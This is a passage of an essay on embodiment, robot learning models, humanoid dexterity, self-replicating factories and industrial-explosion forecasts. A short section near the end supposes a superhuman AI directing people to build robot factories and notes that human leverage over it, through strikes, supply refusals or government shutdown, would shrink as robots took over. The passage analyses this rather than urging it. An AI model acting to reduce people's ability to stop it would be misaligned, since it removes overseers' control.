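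Brooks instead proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system must get all its knowledge from physical sensors and express all its goals as physical actions. He argued that such a system has little need for an internal description of its surroundings, because "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot only has to sense it in the right way and often enough.

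Brooks supported this with the evolutionary history that Moravec used to explain his paradox. Brooks dated the first vertebrates to 550 million years ago and writing to less than 5,000 years ago. He inferred that language and reasoning are fairly simple once a creature can sense, move and survive.

The dates are good evidence that perception and movement are hard, but much weaker evidence that engineers must build reasoning on top of them. Animals had to find food long before any of their descendants could reason abstractly, whereas people supply a computer program's electricity. Brooks considered the opposite reading, that symbols were the key invention and engineers could start with them, but rejected it because mobile robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his own. This was a reasonable comparison between robots, but it didn't show what a program without a body might do.

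Herbert, a robot that collected empty drink cans from people's desks, shows how far Brooks took the idea. The part of the program that found cans drove the robot until its arm was in front of one, but sent no message to the part that controlled the arm. That part began to extend the arm when it detected that the wheels had stopped. The fingers closed when something broke an infrared beam between them. If a person put a can in the robot's hand, the robot also carried it away, because nothing in the program depended on how the can had got there.

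Brooks argued most directly against internal descriptions in "Intelligence without Representation" (1991). Many readers thought he wanted to ban them. A later history of the paper, also called *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his reply that he rejected the traditional schemes and explicit goals but allowed "partial models of the world". One of his robots, Toto, did build a map, in which each landmark was a small active program linked to its neighbours.

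### Genghis and its layers

Genghis was a six-legged walking robot that weighed one kilogram. It had 12 motors, 12 force sensors, six heat sensors, two whiskers and a tilt sensor. Brooks controlled it with a scheme he called the subsumption architecture, in which each layer of the program connects sensors to motors and adds one ability to the layers below it:

1. Stand up.
2. Walk, without using any sensors.
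3. Use the force sensors to adapt to rough ground.
4. Use them to lift a leg over an obstacle.
5. Use the tilt sensor to turn off the adaptation to rough ground when it would be unhelpful.
6. Use the whiskers to lift the feet over obstacles.
7. Use the heat sensors to detect people, and walk only when someone is there.
8. Change the swing of particular legs to follow a moving person.

Each layer consists of small units that wait for a message or a timer and then send a message. A higher layer can block a lower layer's messages or replace them with its own, but only for two ticks of the clock, about 0.08 seconds on most of Brooks's robots. It has to keep sending messages to stay in control. If it stops, the lower layer takes over again almost at once, so a robot that loses track of a person can still walk and stand.

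No part of Genghis's program modeled the whole robot, or even a whole leg. Someone watching Genghis would have said it was following a person, but the program had no description of a person and no stated goal of following one. Brooks's group built the program in layers, adding each without changing the earlier ones, and the robot handled rough ground well.

Brooks acknowledged that he didn't know how to make more than about a dozen behaviours cooperate, or how to automate the design of new ones, so people had to invent each layer by hand. He rejected almost everything about the symbolic approach behind Cyc, but his robots shared its main weakness, which was that progress depended on how much people could add.

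### Cog

Cog was Brooks's attempt to move from insect-like robots to a humanlike one. The project is usually dated to 1993, when he and his colleague Lynn Andrea Stein published a proposal for it, although in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (Brooks, 2025) he dates the start to 1992. Brooks and Stein reasoned that human thought grows out of bodily experience, so a machine would need a body and history similar to a person's to think like one. Cog would start with simple skills, as a baby does, and build abstract ones on them while people played with it and taught it.

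The robot had a head, a torso and two arms, but no legs. Each eye had one camera for a wide view and another for detail. Over about ten years, Brooks's students gave it many of the skills of a young infant. It could follow a moving object with its eyes and head. It learned to reach for things it was looking at by trying, seeing where its hand ended up and correcting the error. It could turn a crank or pass a Slinky from hand to hand by adjusting its rhythm to the forces on its arms. In later experiments, it poked at objects to find out which parts of a scene moved together.

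Cog never acquired language, and its skills remained mostly separate demonstrations. The abstract thinking meant to grow out of them did not appear. Artificial Human Companions, a website that tells the story of Brooks's approach, describes it as a revolution that seems to have petered out. It quotes Brooks saying in a 2016 interview, "Not much progress was made".

This outcome counts against the hope that a human-like body and human-like experience would supply most of what was missing. It doesn't refute the embodiment thesis, since the thesis is only that a body is necessary, not that it is enough. Cog had a rough copy of a human upper body but nothing close to a baby's capacity to learn.

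### Intelligence without a body

Language models are a much better test, because they have the learning capacity but no body. If intelligence requires a system to sense and act in the world, a program trained on text should be able to imitate people's sentences but fail at problems that need real understanding. By 2026 such models were writing most of the code at leading AI laboratories and proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. In his 2025 essay, Brooks acknowledged that they had succeeded with "none of the long expected grounding in experience in the real world", and that most researchers, including him, had found this head-spinning.

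Defenders of the thesis can reply that a language model's intelligence still depends on bodily experience, which it gets secondhand from people's writing. Millions of writers have burned their fingers, carried heavy suitcases and dropped glasses. Their writing reflects how the world behaves, and a model that learns to predict their sentences learns some of that too.

The reply is probably right, but it gives up the claim that matters for the classical route, which is that the machine itself needs a body. If a machine can inherit experience from text, only the people whose experience it inherits must have had bodies. Current models also learn from photographs and video, and can learn more about the world this way without a body.

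Another defence of the thesis is that a system that can't make a bed isn't generally intelligent, even if it can prove theorems. That makes the thesis true almost by definition, since no program without a body can make a bed. It would also imply that people born with almost no control of their limbs aren't generally intelligent. Some of them develop normal intelligence, which suggests that acting on the world is not essential. They do see, hear and feel, so their case doesn't show whether sensing is essential.

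Inherited experience should have gaps where people have written little down. Nobody explains in a book exactly how hard to squeeze a wet glass, because nobody can put it into words. Inherited experience also won't include facts that no one has yet observed, and a superhuman scientist without a body would need people or laboratory equipment to discover them. A body is therefore useful for gathering new knowledge and essential for manual work, but it no longer looks necessary for superhuman thought.

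Alan Turing had weighed the same choice in 1948. As Brooks recounts, Turing thought the surest way to build an intelligent machine was to replace every part of a person with machinery and let the result "roam the countryside". He decided this was too hard for the technology of the time. Language models have since allowed engineers to start instead with a network that already encodes a great deal of knowledge and give it a body afterwards.

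### How a robot model works

Engineers call such a system a vision-language-action model, because it takes in pictures and words and produces movements. Physical Intelligence, an American company that makes these models for other firms' robots, released one called π0.7 in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, explain how it controls a robot with two arms:

1. Cameras at the front of the robot and on each wrist take pictures. The model receives these along with a few pictures from the preceding seconds and the current positions of the robot's joints.
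2. It also receives an instruction such as "peel vegetables" and the immediate step, such as "pick up the peeler".
3. A network with 4 billion parameters processes all of this. Google had already trained it on images and text, so it can recognise a peeler before it has ever controlled a robot.
4. A smaller network starts with random numbers and refines them in five passes into 50 successive motor commands. Most of the robots carry out 50 commands per second, so this is one second of movement.
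5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands. The model then produces a new batch from newer pictures.

The basic training method is imitation. People operate the robots by remote control, and training adjusts the networks to raise the average value of

log *π*(*a* | *o*, *C*)

Here *a* is the sequence of commands in a recording, *o* is the readings from the robot's cameras and joints, and *C* is the instruction and any other guidance. *π* is the probability the model assigns to those commands. The random start in step 4 matters because there is usually more than one good way to move. If one person reaches around the left of a cup and another around the right, a model that averaged their movements would knock the cup over. Starting from random numbers lets the model settle on one path.

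Imitation normally requires good examples, but Ai and colleagues also used clumsy and failed ones. They labelled each recording with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is working, its prompt specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a shorter time than most recordings of that task. They tested this on laundry by training models on the best 30% of the recordings, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of them. The models trained with labels kept improving as the data grew, even though its average quality fell. Adding poor examples could make models worse if they were trained without labels.

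Some of the recordings came from the robots' own practice. Earlier models had practised single tasks, such as making espresso, by reinforcement learning, and their attempts became training data for π0.7. It matched those models at every task Ai and colleagues compared. AlphaZero also learned from its own attempts, but it could play millions of games in a few hours, while a robot folding shirts has to wait for real cloth to fall. Developers partly get around this by training in simulation, which works well for walking but less well for soft or sticky things, which are hard to simulate.

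π0.7 can also work towards a goal image. A separate network, trained on web images and videos, generates a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, and π0.7 produces movements that lead towards it. The robot needed these images to move food from a microwave to a fridge, because its training data only showed food being moved from a fridge to a microwave.

Google DeepMind divides the work differently. In its *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, one model plans the steps of a task and talks to people, while another turns each step into movements. The planning model also checks progress and can retry a failed step. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) introduced this version on 10 November as the laboratory's most capable, with better dexterity, reliability and safety. InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026) adds that it was designed to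 learn faster.

### Tests in unfamiliar rooms

Vinge's test for a robot was whether it could work in a bathroom that nobody had prepared for it. Ai and colleagues tried π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that had not appeared in its training data. They used 14 scenarios, each with three to six instructions for tasks such as tidying, opening furniture and wiping up spills. π0.7 followed a large majority of the instructions and did much better than earlier models. The older π0.5 had already cleaned up unfamiliar rooms in April 2025, but Physical Intelligence called it "far from perfect".

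The score was the share of individual instructions the robot followed, which gives a higher figure than the share of jobs it finished. If its mistakes are independent, a robot that follows 90% of its instructions will get through five in a row only about 59% of the time. Across all the experiments, π0.7 often succeeded in more than 90% of attempts at tasks it had trained on, and in 60% to 80% of attempts at unfamiliar ones. Ai and colleagues warned that with so much training data, it is hard to be sure that any task is new.

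The researchers also compared the model with people. They asked it to fold shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, although all its folding data came from smaller and lighter ones. It succeeded 80% of the time. Ten expert operators, who had an average of 375 hours' experience but had never folded a shirt with the large arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time. The model therefore did about as well as people folding shirts by remote control with an awkward machine for the first time. The researchers did not compare it with people using their own hands, who would rarely fail.

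The way the model learned new jobs is more impressive. It had no robot data on cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer and could not do it when simply told to, but it could when a person talked it through the steps. Ai and colleagues then trained a second network on the spoken instructions so that it could give similar ones, and the robot did about as well without the person. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* likens this recombination of skills to the way a language model reassembles pieces of text. The skill is fragile, though. In an article reposted by BusinessGhana, one of the researchers recalled that an early air-fryer test succeeded only 5% of the time, and that the rate rose to 95% after half an hour spent rewording the instructions.

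Humanoids are at an earlier stage. In July 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) described the first Gemini model to control an entire humanoid. Asked to put a watering can in a green bin on the bottom shelf, an Apollo 2 robot walked to a table, picked up the can, carried it to the shelves and put it in the right bin. Moravec had expected roughly this of his lizard-level robots by 2010. Parada acknowledged the robots still needed to move faster, and Constantin (2026) judged in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* that their dexterity still lagged.

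The results varied widely with the hand. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*, which reproduces figures from DeepMind's charts, reports that a two-fingered gripper succeeded at precise insertion 89.6% of the time, while a five-fingered hand sealed a ziplock bag only 40% of the time. The tasks were different, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the fingers alone. But DeepMind described work with several fingers as still challenging, and humanoid makers need this ability most.

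### Can a robot learn dexterity from video?

Tesla and the robot company Figure plan to teach their humanoids mainly with video of people at work. According to a report that Brooks quotes, Tesla's workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold shirts or pick things up. Figure argues that a humanoid can learn directly from a person's movements because it has the same shape as a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that investors are putting billions of dollars into such robots.

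Brooks thinks this will fail because the videos leave out touch. He accepts that learning from huge amounts of data transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language. But in each case, he argues, people had already worked out how to capture the right signal. Telephone engineers knew which parts of a sound a listener needs, and photography and writing preserve what a viewer or reader needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record a touch, send it elsewhere and play it back.

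The human hand provides rich touch information. About 17,000 receptors in the skin of each hand respond to light pressure, including some 1,000 at each fingertip, and others detect vibration, stretching and the first tiny slip of an object. Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled and dropped matches, and the task took four times as long.

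The experiment shows that touch makes a hand much faster and surer. It also shows that a person can light a match without feeling in her fingertips, although the woman in the experiment could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and had a lifetime of practice. A robot that took half a minute to light each match might still be useful, but it couldn't replace a factory worker who does similar tasks all day.

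Brooks also doubts that current systems learn the right thing. Most learn which movement to make in response to the current sensor readings, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go. He expects it to take more than ten years for anyone to profit from humanoids with even minimal dexterity.

The best answer from developers is what their robots can now do. Brooks had pointed to fifteen everyday challenges that his colleague Benjie Holson proposed as a "humanoid robot Olympics", including hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. Three months later, Physical Intelligence announced in "Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics" that it had trained a model to do a series of very difficult tasks. A later model, π0.7, made a peanut butter sandwich, turned a shirt inside out and drove through a door without special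 training for each task. It also peeled vegetables and made espresso. Its inputs are camera images and joint positions, with no touch-sensor readings.

The same company also found that as its models grew, they became better at learning from videos of people. That only partly supports Figure and Tesla, because the company combined the videos with a large amount of data from real robots. Its robots also have grippers with two flat jaws instead of hands. Holson had explained that folding laundry suits such robots because it needs little force, a pinch grip is enough, and an error of a centimetre or two does no harm.

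Brooks underestimated how much useful work a robot can do by sight, but nobody has yet refuted his prediction about humanoid hands, and DeepMind's results with the ziplock bag fit it well. If touch turns out to be essential, engineers can add it. Brooks describes an experiment at MIT in which a person controls a robot hand attached to a glove and feels the forces on its joints, while sensors on the robot's fingers record each contact. Collecting enough of this data would be slow and expensive, but that is more a reason for delay than a permanent barrier.

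Brooks and the makers of humanoid robots both have a commercial interest in the dispute, since his company builds wheeled warehouse robots and competes with them for investment. Fernholz's *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics* quotes him describing his method as finding an assumption that everyone shares and negating it. His record is mixed. In a 1988 magazine column, *AI* (Brooks, 1988), he wrote that the new excitement about neural networks was another round of hype. He was right that they were nowhere near ready, and in 2025 he pointed out that they had needed decades of further research and vastly larger networks. But they eventually did much of what their early supporters had promised, so his warnings have been a better guide to how long a method will take than to whether it will work.

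### Robots at work

Driverless cars are the clearest case of robots working in public without a person at the controls. By 2025, Waymo, a sister company of Google, was carrying paying passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. Remote staff can give advice when the software cannot determine what a car should do. Even Brooks writes that people now expect human-level city driving from such cars. Driving may have come before handling objects partly because cameras and other distance sensors are well suited to a driver's main task of avoiding contact, whereas a hand's main task begins on contact.

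Robot arms have also started to do paid work. Physical Intelligence (2026) published results from two firms that use its models. Ultra's robots pack real orders in American warehouses, and one worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. Weave's robots fold customers' clothes at a laundromat in San Francisco. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports 92% autonomy for the laundry robot and a packing rate of 165 items per hour. When a robot gets stuck, remote staff take over, and recordings of their work help to train the next model. Adding Weave's data to the model's early training halved how often staff had to step in.

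The remaining few per cent greatly affect how much labour the robots save. If autonomy means the share of time that a robot works alone, people controlled the packing robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift, and would control the laundry robot for about 38. One remote worker could then look after at most 27 packing robots or 12 laundry robots, and in practice fewer, because several robots may need help at once. That would still save a lot of work, but the savings would quickly disappear if the robots were much slower than people. Neither firm's results include how fast a person does the same job.

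In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened its models to more companies. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) shows a wheel loader scooping material into a truck at a commercial site in Utah, with no operator inside the machine. This doesn't rule out someone watching from a distance, and the video runs at twice the real speed. For each new use, a company must record demonstrations, train the model on them, test it, and use the failures to decide what to record next. The models give engineers a head start, but they can't yet begin any new job after just a short explanation. Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, reports that investors may nevertheless value the company at about $20 billion.

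The figures for humanoids mostly concern plans and orders rather than robots already built or in use. In the critical essay *They're coming for our bodies*, Shah (2026) reports that Tesla has converted car assembly lines at its California factory to make its Optimus robot, and that Elon Musk hopes to build a million a year. More than 10,000 people have ordered a $20,000 household humanoid called Neo.

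Companies are also still testing humanoids on jobs that people do now. In early December, AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* listed an 18-month contract to try Agility's Digit humanoid in aircraft inspections at an American air force base. Such a trial may show whether the robot can do the job, but a buyer would also need to know how many hours it works without help and what each hour costs. *Robotics & physical AI* also listed a report that the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and Moonshot had begun working on models for robots.

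Brooks expects plenty of humanoids in fifteen years. He thinks people will go on using the name for machines that look like neither today's humanoids nor human beings.

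## Factories that build themselves

People still run the factories that make robots. If robots could build more robots and factories with little human labour, each new robot would add to the workforce, and output would compound. Researchers call this feedback an industrial explosion. It is the main way an intelligence explosion inside a data centre could spread to the physical world.

Going from 10,000 robots to a billion is a 100,000-fold increase, or about 17 doublings. That would take about 17 years if the number doubled every year, and 85 if it doubled every five years. The pace depends on how long a set of robots and factories takes to make a second set, and on what runs short along the way.

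### Von Neumann's automaton

In the late 1940s John von Neumann worked out how a machine could reproduce. The obvious difficulty is that the machine needs a complete description of itself. If the description is part of the machine, it must also describe itself, and that description needs another inside it, without end. Von Neumann avoided this by dividing the machine into four parts:

1. A constructor reads a description and builds the machine it specifies from a stock of parts.
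2. A copier duplicates a description without interpreting it.
3. A controller runs the constructor, then the copier, and puts the copied description into the new machine.
4. A stored description covers the constructor, the copier and the controller, but not itself.

The machine uses the description twice, first as instructions and then as something to copy, so the description never has to contain itself. Living cells do the same with DNA, which they translate into proteins and separately duplicate. Von Neumann worked out this scheme several years before Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953. He also saw that the description could specify an extra machine, which every descendant would then carry. Descendants would inherit copying errors too, which would allow evolution.

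Von Neumann first imagined his self-reproducing machine surrounded by ready-made parts. A later version, which Arthur Burks published in 1966 after von Neumann's death, was a pattern on an endless grid of cells, each with 29 possible states. Both versions show that self-reproduction involves no contradiction, but they don't address where a real machine would get its motors.

### A factory for the Moon

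NASA took up that problem in the summer of 1980, when it brought engineers and academics together at the University of Santa Clara in California. One team designed a factory that would copy itself from lunar soil. The report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, edited by Robert Freitas and William Gilbreath, came out in 1982. Rockets would land a "seed" of about 100 tonnes with these subsystems:

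- Paving robots focus sunlight on the soil with mirrors and melt it into a hard floor.
- Mining robots dig up soil and take it to a chemical plant.
- The chemical plant separates it into metals, silicon, oxygen and other materials, partly by dissolving it in acid that the plant recovers and uses again.
- A parts shop casts molten rock and metal in moulds and finishes the pieces with lasers.
- Assembly robots put the parts together, and small vehicles carry them around.
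- A central computer directs the work, and radio beacons help the robots find their way.
- A canopy of solar cells supplies the power.

The team expected the seed factory, which nobody has built, to produce its own mass in about a year. Ten years of doubling would turn one factory into about a thousand, with a combined mass of 100,000 tonnes.

The study used "closure" to mean the share of such a factory's parts that the factory can make itself. For full closure, the factory must make every kind of part, in sufficient numbers and fast enough. The team thought 90 to 96% closure by mass was achievable. The rest would have to come from Earth, mostly light parts that are hard to manufacture, such as computer chips, ball bearings and precision instruments. Engineers call these parts "vitamins" because the system needs only a little of them but cannot grow without them.

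At 96% closure, each new factory needs 4 tonnes from Earth. If rockets can deliver 400 tonnes a year, they can supply 100 new factories a year. The number of factories doubles every year for the first seven years, reaching 128, and then grows by 100 a year. After 17 years the Moon has about 1,100 factories, instead of the 131,000 that continued doubling would have produced. Raising closure to 98% would halve the imports per factory but add only about one more year of doubling. As long as the factories need any vitamins, deliveries from Earth will eventually limit how fast their number can grow.

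The last few per cent are also the hardest to eliminate. A lunar factory might need only a few kilograms of chips, but making them would require a chip plant, whose machines have parts from many specialised suppliers.

### The missing part on Earth

A factory on Earth can buy its bearings, so closure matters for the economy as a whole, not for a single site. The world's industries together already make every part they use, including the machines that make other machines, but they can't manufacture workers. Robots that could do all physical work, directed by AI that could do all the thinking, would fill that gap.

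Some components would still run short long before others. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) compares the parts robots need with world production. Bearings, which NASA's team expected to import, are plentiful on Earth, where factories make tens of billions a year. The tightest limit is the supply of precision reducers, gearboxes between a motor and a joint that lower speed to increase force. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40. If every suitable reducer in the world went to humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year, about thirty times the 2025 output.

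Reducers are much easier to make than advanced chips because they need accuracy to micrometres rather than nanometres and don't require clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think very strong demand could raise reducer output 10 to 30 times by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. That output would supply fewer robots if they had dexterous hands, whose small joints could triple the number of reducers each robot needs.

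### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought set out the best-known account in a 2025 paper, *The Industrial Explosion*. They expect three stages:

| Stage | Who does the physical work | Pace | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-directed labour | People, guided by AI | Output rises about tenfold within a few years | Willing workers, existing factories, chips to run the AI |
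| Robot factories | Robots | One doubling in about a year | Capable robots, with energy, ore and components growing as fast as they do |
| Nanotechnology | Machines that build with molecules | Eventually one doubling in days or weeks | Devices nobody has yet built |

The tenfold figure is a judgement about how much more the present workforce could produce if AI gave every worker expert guidance and organised the work better. The one-year figure has firmer support because it assumes roughly today's physical technology, which lets other researchers check it against economic statistics.

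*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 analysis, starts with American input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. It adds the equipment each industry uses and how quickly that equipment wears out. It then calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow if every industry put all its output into expansion. Economists name this rate after von Neumann too, because he devised a model of a growing economy.

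The analysis replaces physical workers with robots that cost $30,000 each. A robot that works around the clock and does $30 worth of work an hour produces about $260,000 a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. The economy takes much longer to double, because the mines, steelworks and power stations have to double as well. If equipment ran as intensively as in a national emergency, the growth rate would be 0.788 a year, and the economy would double in about ten and a half months. If robots and computing cost ten times as much and factories kept their present hours, doubling would take just over two years. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* also estimates about one doubling a year, but it uses the same kind of tables, so the two estimates are not independent.

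Mining poorer deposits of copper, nickel and zinc would take two to three times as much equipment, but this lowers the growth rate by only about 0.02. Oil is a larger obstacle, because building enough capital for an economy four times the present size would largely exhaust the world's reserves. Burning coal instead would be disastrous for the climate. Solar power with batteries, or nuclear power, would let growth continue at a somewhat slower rate.

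The same analysis estimates the electricity and chips that a billion robots would need. Each robot body would draw about 1 kilowatt, and a server that performs 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second would draw about 12 kilowatts. If a robot needs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, the level that Carlsmith thought would probably match a brain, one server can run 30 robots. A billion robots and their servers would then use about 1.4 billion kilowatts, roughly two fifths of the world's current electricity generation. Each robot's share of a server and its data centre would cost about $14,000, half the price of the body. If the AI needed ten times as much computing, that share would cost $140,000, and chips would become by far the largest expense.

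The main dispute in the comments on the analysis is whether chips would slow the explosion. The author argues that chips are a small part of the equipment an economy needs, and that starting more production early can make up for long manufacturing times. A reader replied that a very complex industry with long lead times may not expand on demand, however much money it receives, and that chips might become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling even if they weren't at the first. The tables can't settle this because they model an industry as expanding in proportion to its inputs, whereas a single company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

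The forecast for nanotechnology rests on two much looser comparisons, one with living things and one with experience curves. Duckweed, a small floating plant, doubles its mass in a few days using sunlight and dissolved nutrients, so physics allows very fast replication. Solar panels, which follow an experience curve, have become about 20% cheaper with every doubling of the number ever made. Suppose that robots improved in the same way, with the first doubling taking a year and each later one taking 20% less time than the one before. The 17 doublings from 10,000 robots to a billion would take just under five years instead of 17, and the last would take ten days.

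In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doublings every week. The experience curve alone doesn't establish that case, because a product can get cheaper without its factory getting any faster to build. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai was built unusually quickly, and it still took 168 days. Doubling every ten days would require manufacturing without such buildings, and duckweed is evidence only that this is possible.

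### The build-up in AI 2040

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, places an industrial explosion in a detailed political scenario. In 2029, the United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence, delaying its arrival from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this plan rather than forecasting it, but does predict that the effects it depicts would follow if governments adopted it. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the group gives this plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening.

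The governments in the scenario severely limit robot production, but world output still grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling every 16 months on average. Growth reaches about 85% a year by 2032 or 2033, close to a ceiling of one doubling a year.

If the world built 5 million humanoids in 2030 and their production grew only as fast as the rest of the economy, a 200-fold increase would bring it to a billion a year in 2040. Denain and Rivière consider 5 to 10 million a year plausible by the end of 2030, but only if an enormous surge in demand begins at the end of 2027. Such a surge requires robots that can do most manual work, which nobody sells yet.

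In this scenario, governments pause AI in the mid-2030s, when it is better, cheaper and faster than the top human experts but not yet superintelligent. Growth comes mainly from the number of AI and robot workers rather than from ideas that people could never understand. An industrial explosion could therefore transform the world before any singularity in Vinge's sense.

### Boats, chips and wartime factories

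George Hotz, whose company comma makes a hardware product about as complex as a mobile phone, ridiculed the scenario within days of its release. Writing as geohot (2026) in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, he argued that intelligence is the bottleneck for only a few things. He gave the example of suppliers who send the wrong part, or a part that fails after 20 minutes. About a picture of a data centre in the ocean, he asked, "Did you consider the barnacles?" He also pointed out that the boat from China takes three weeks however good its software is, and that a chip takes three months to make even though people are barely involved.

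Hotz is right that more intelligence won't shorten these delays by much. But a delay is different from a limit on growth. A chip plant has many batches in progress at once, so it can deliver every day even though each chip takes three months, and two plants deliver twice as much. A simple model shows the cost of waiting. If equipment grows at rate *g*<sub>0</sub> when new machines start work at once, and every new machine instead waits for a time *τ*, the actual rate *g* satisfies

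*g* = *g*<sub>0</sub> e<sup>−*gτ*</sup>

At the rate of 0.788 from the input-output tables, a three-month wait lengthens each doubling from 10.5 months to 12.5, and a two-year wait lengthens it to 22. Delays of this size slow an industrial explosion but don't prevent it.

They slow learning more. An engineer who needs to see one chip before designing the next can try only four designs a year, even with a second factory. Hotz's finicky details also slow learning, since people usually discover them one at a time, by building something and watching it fail. His objection is therefore much stronger against weekly doublings, which depend on many rounds of improvement, than against robots that copy a working factory.

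Supply chains can also speed up when demand is urgent enough. Denain and Rivière compared how fast production grew before and after several sudden shocks. American fighter production grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before mobilisation for the Second World War and 2.8 a year during it. For American tanks, the annual factor rose from 2.6 to 4.5. In the cases they considered most comparable to robots, the annual factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. Recent factory conversions have also been quick. Ford refitted a huge plant in Louisville for electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

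Wartime industry had a large advantage, however, because car makers already had buildings, machine tools and trained workers that they could switch to military production. After a few doublings, an economy runs out of factories to convert and has to build new ones, along with the mines and power stations that supply them. Synthetic rubber is a better guide to that situation, because America had almost no such industry before the war. Building one took four years, even with massive government funding. The wartime record is therefore good evidence that the first few doublings could be fast, but weak evidence about later ones.

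A guest in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* expected 10 to 20 years to pass between a working humanoid prototype and 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. Going from 10,000 robots to a billion in that time requires a doubling every 7 to 14 months, about as fast as the robot factories in Forethought's paper. The guest disagrees with the paper mainly about when this growth would start, because they thought present humanoids were nowhere near good enough.

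The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect much slower growth. They think AI abilities are already exploding, but call economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable guess. At 10%, an economy doubles in about seven years. *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that such predictions implicitly deny that full automation will happen. That is largely true over the long run, but an economy could also be slow to automate after the technology exists. The analysis itself says that the American economy has too many services and too little heavy industry for the fastest growth, and would need several years to change.

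Growth also needs someone who wants the output. One reader of the analysis asked who would buy a car every other day. Another replied that automated factories can expand without consumers, either for the sake of expansion or for an arms race. Such growth might do little for the people living in that economy. According to the analysis, the economy would double about every two years if people consumed a moderate share of its output.

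### What a machine could start without robots

A singularity could happen in software alone, inside existing data centres, while farms, roads and factories stayed much the same for a time. A singularity that transformed production would need materials, energy and a great deal of physical labour.

The software version starts faster but is less certain to keep going. Better software requires new ideas, so the feedback speeds up only if research returns are high enough and experiments don't slow it down. Robot factories can keep doubling without new ideas, because doubling all the robots, mines, power stations and factories doubles output, at least until resources run short. This is one reason to take seriously a claim that Davidson and MacAskill discuss, that the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software.

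A superhuman machine could begin either one without robots. The software version needs only computers and electricity. To transform production, the machine could direct people, who already have the dexterity and sense of touch that robots lack. It could design a factory, order the parts, and guide each worker through a headset or phone. Relatively few people would be enough to start. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories for 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 workers to build and 40,000 to 120,000 staff to run, not counting those who make the components.

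The machine could not keep doubling industrial output through human labor. The number of people grows by less than 1% a year, so once every worker is well directed and well equipped, further growth has to come from robots. Until then, the machine would also depend on people's cooperation. Workers could strike, suppliers could refuse its orders, and a government could close the site. These actions would become less effective as robots took over the work, so people would have the most control over an industrial explosion at its beginning.

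## Enhanced humans and human networks as rival routes

A machine that set off an industrial explosion would at first depend on people's cooperation, which they could withdraw. On the other routes in Vinge's list, people would be part of the superhuman intelligence, either by enhancing themselves with computers or biology or by combining their abilities through networks. Vinge hoped these routes would leave people some influence over what came next.

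### Vinge's case for the human routes

In 1993 Vinge expected amplifying human intelligence to be easier than building pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest design problems in the human brain. Engineers could build on the brain without first working out how it thinks. Ordinary tools were already a start, and he guessed that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could get the top score on any written intelligence test.

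He also valued these routes because, as he said in the interview with Marshall, they would let people guide the transition and ensure that physical humans and human kinds of mind survived it. Vinge (2010) borrowed a division of labour from the writer David Brin, in which computers add processing power like an extra layer of the brain, while the living part supplies desires and goals.

Vinge thought that enhancing humans might not be safe. In 1993 he wrote that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite", because people have evolved to treat competition as deadly. He suggested that a machine built from scratch might be kinder. In 2010 he warned that extreme amplification would not be especially safe if it came abruptly, since "we humans are naturally bloody-minded". But he added that it could also come gradually, which would give everyone else time to adapt.

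### Freestyle chess

In 1993, Vinge suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, to see whether a person could make a strong program stronger. Garry Kasparov tried something similar in 1998, the year after he lost to Deep Blue, when he and Veselin Topalov played a match in which each could consult a computer. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalled that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but the match with computers ended 3–3. The computers caught both players' tactical mistakes, so Kasparov's superior calculation no longer helped him.

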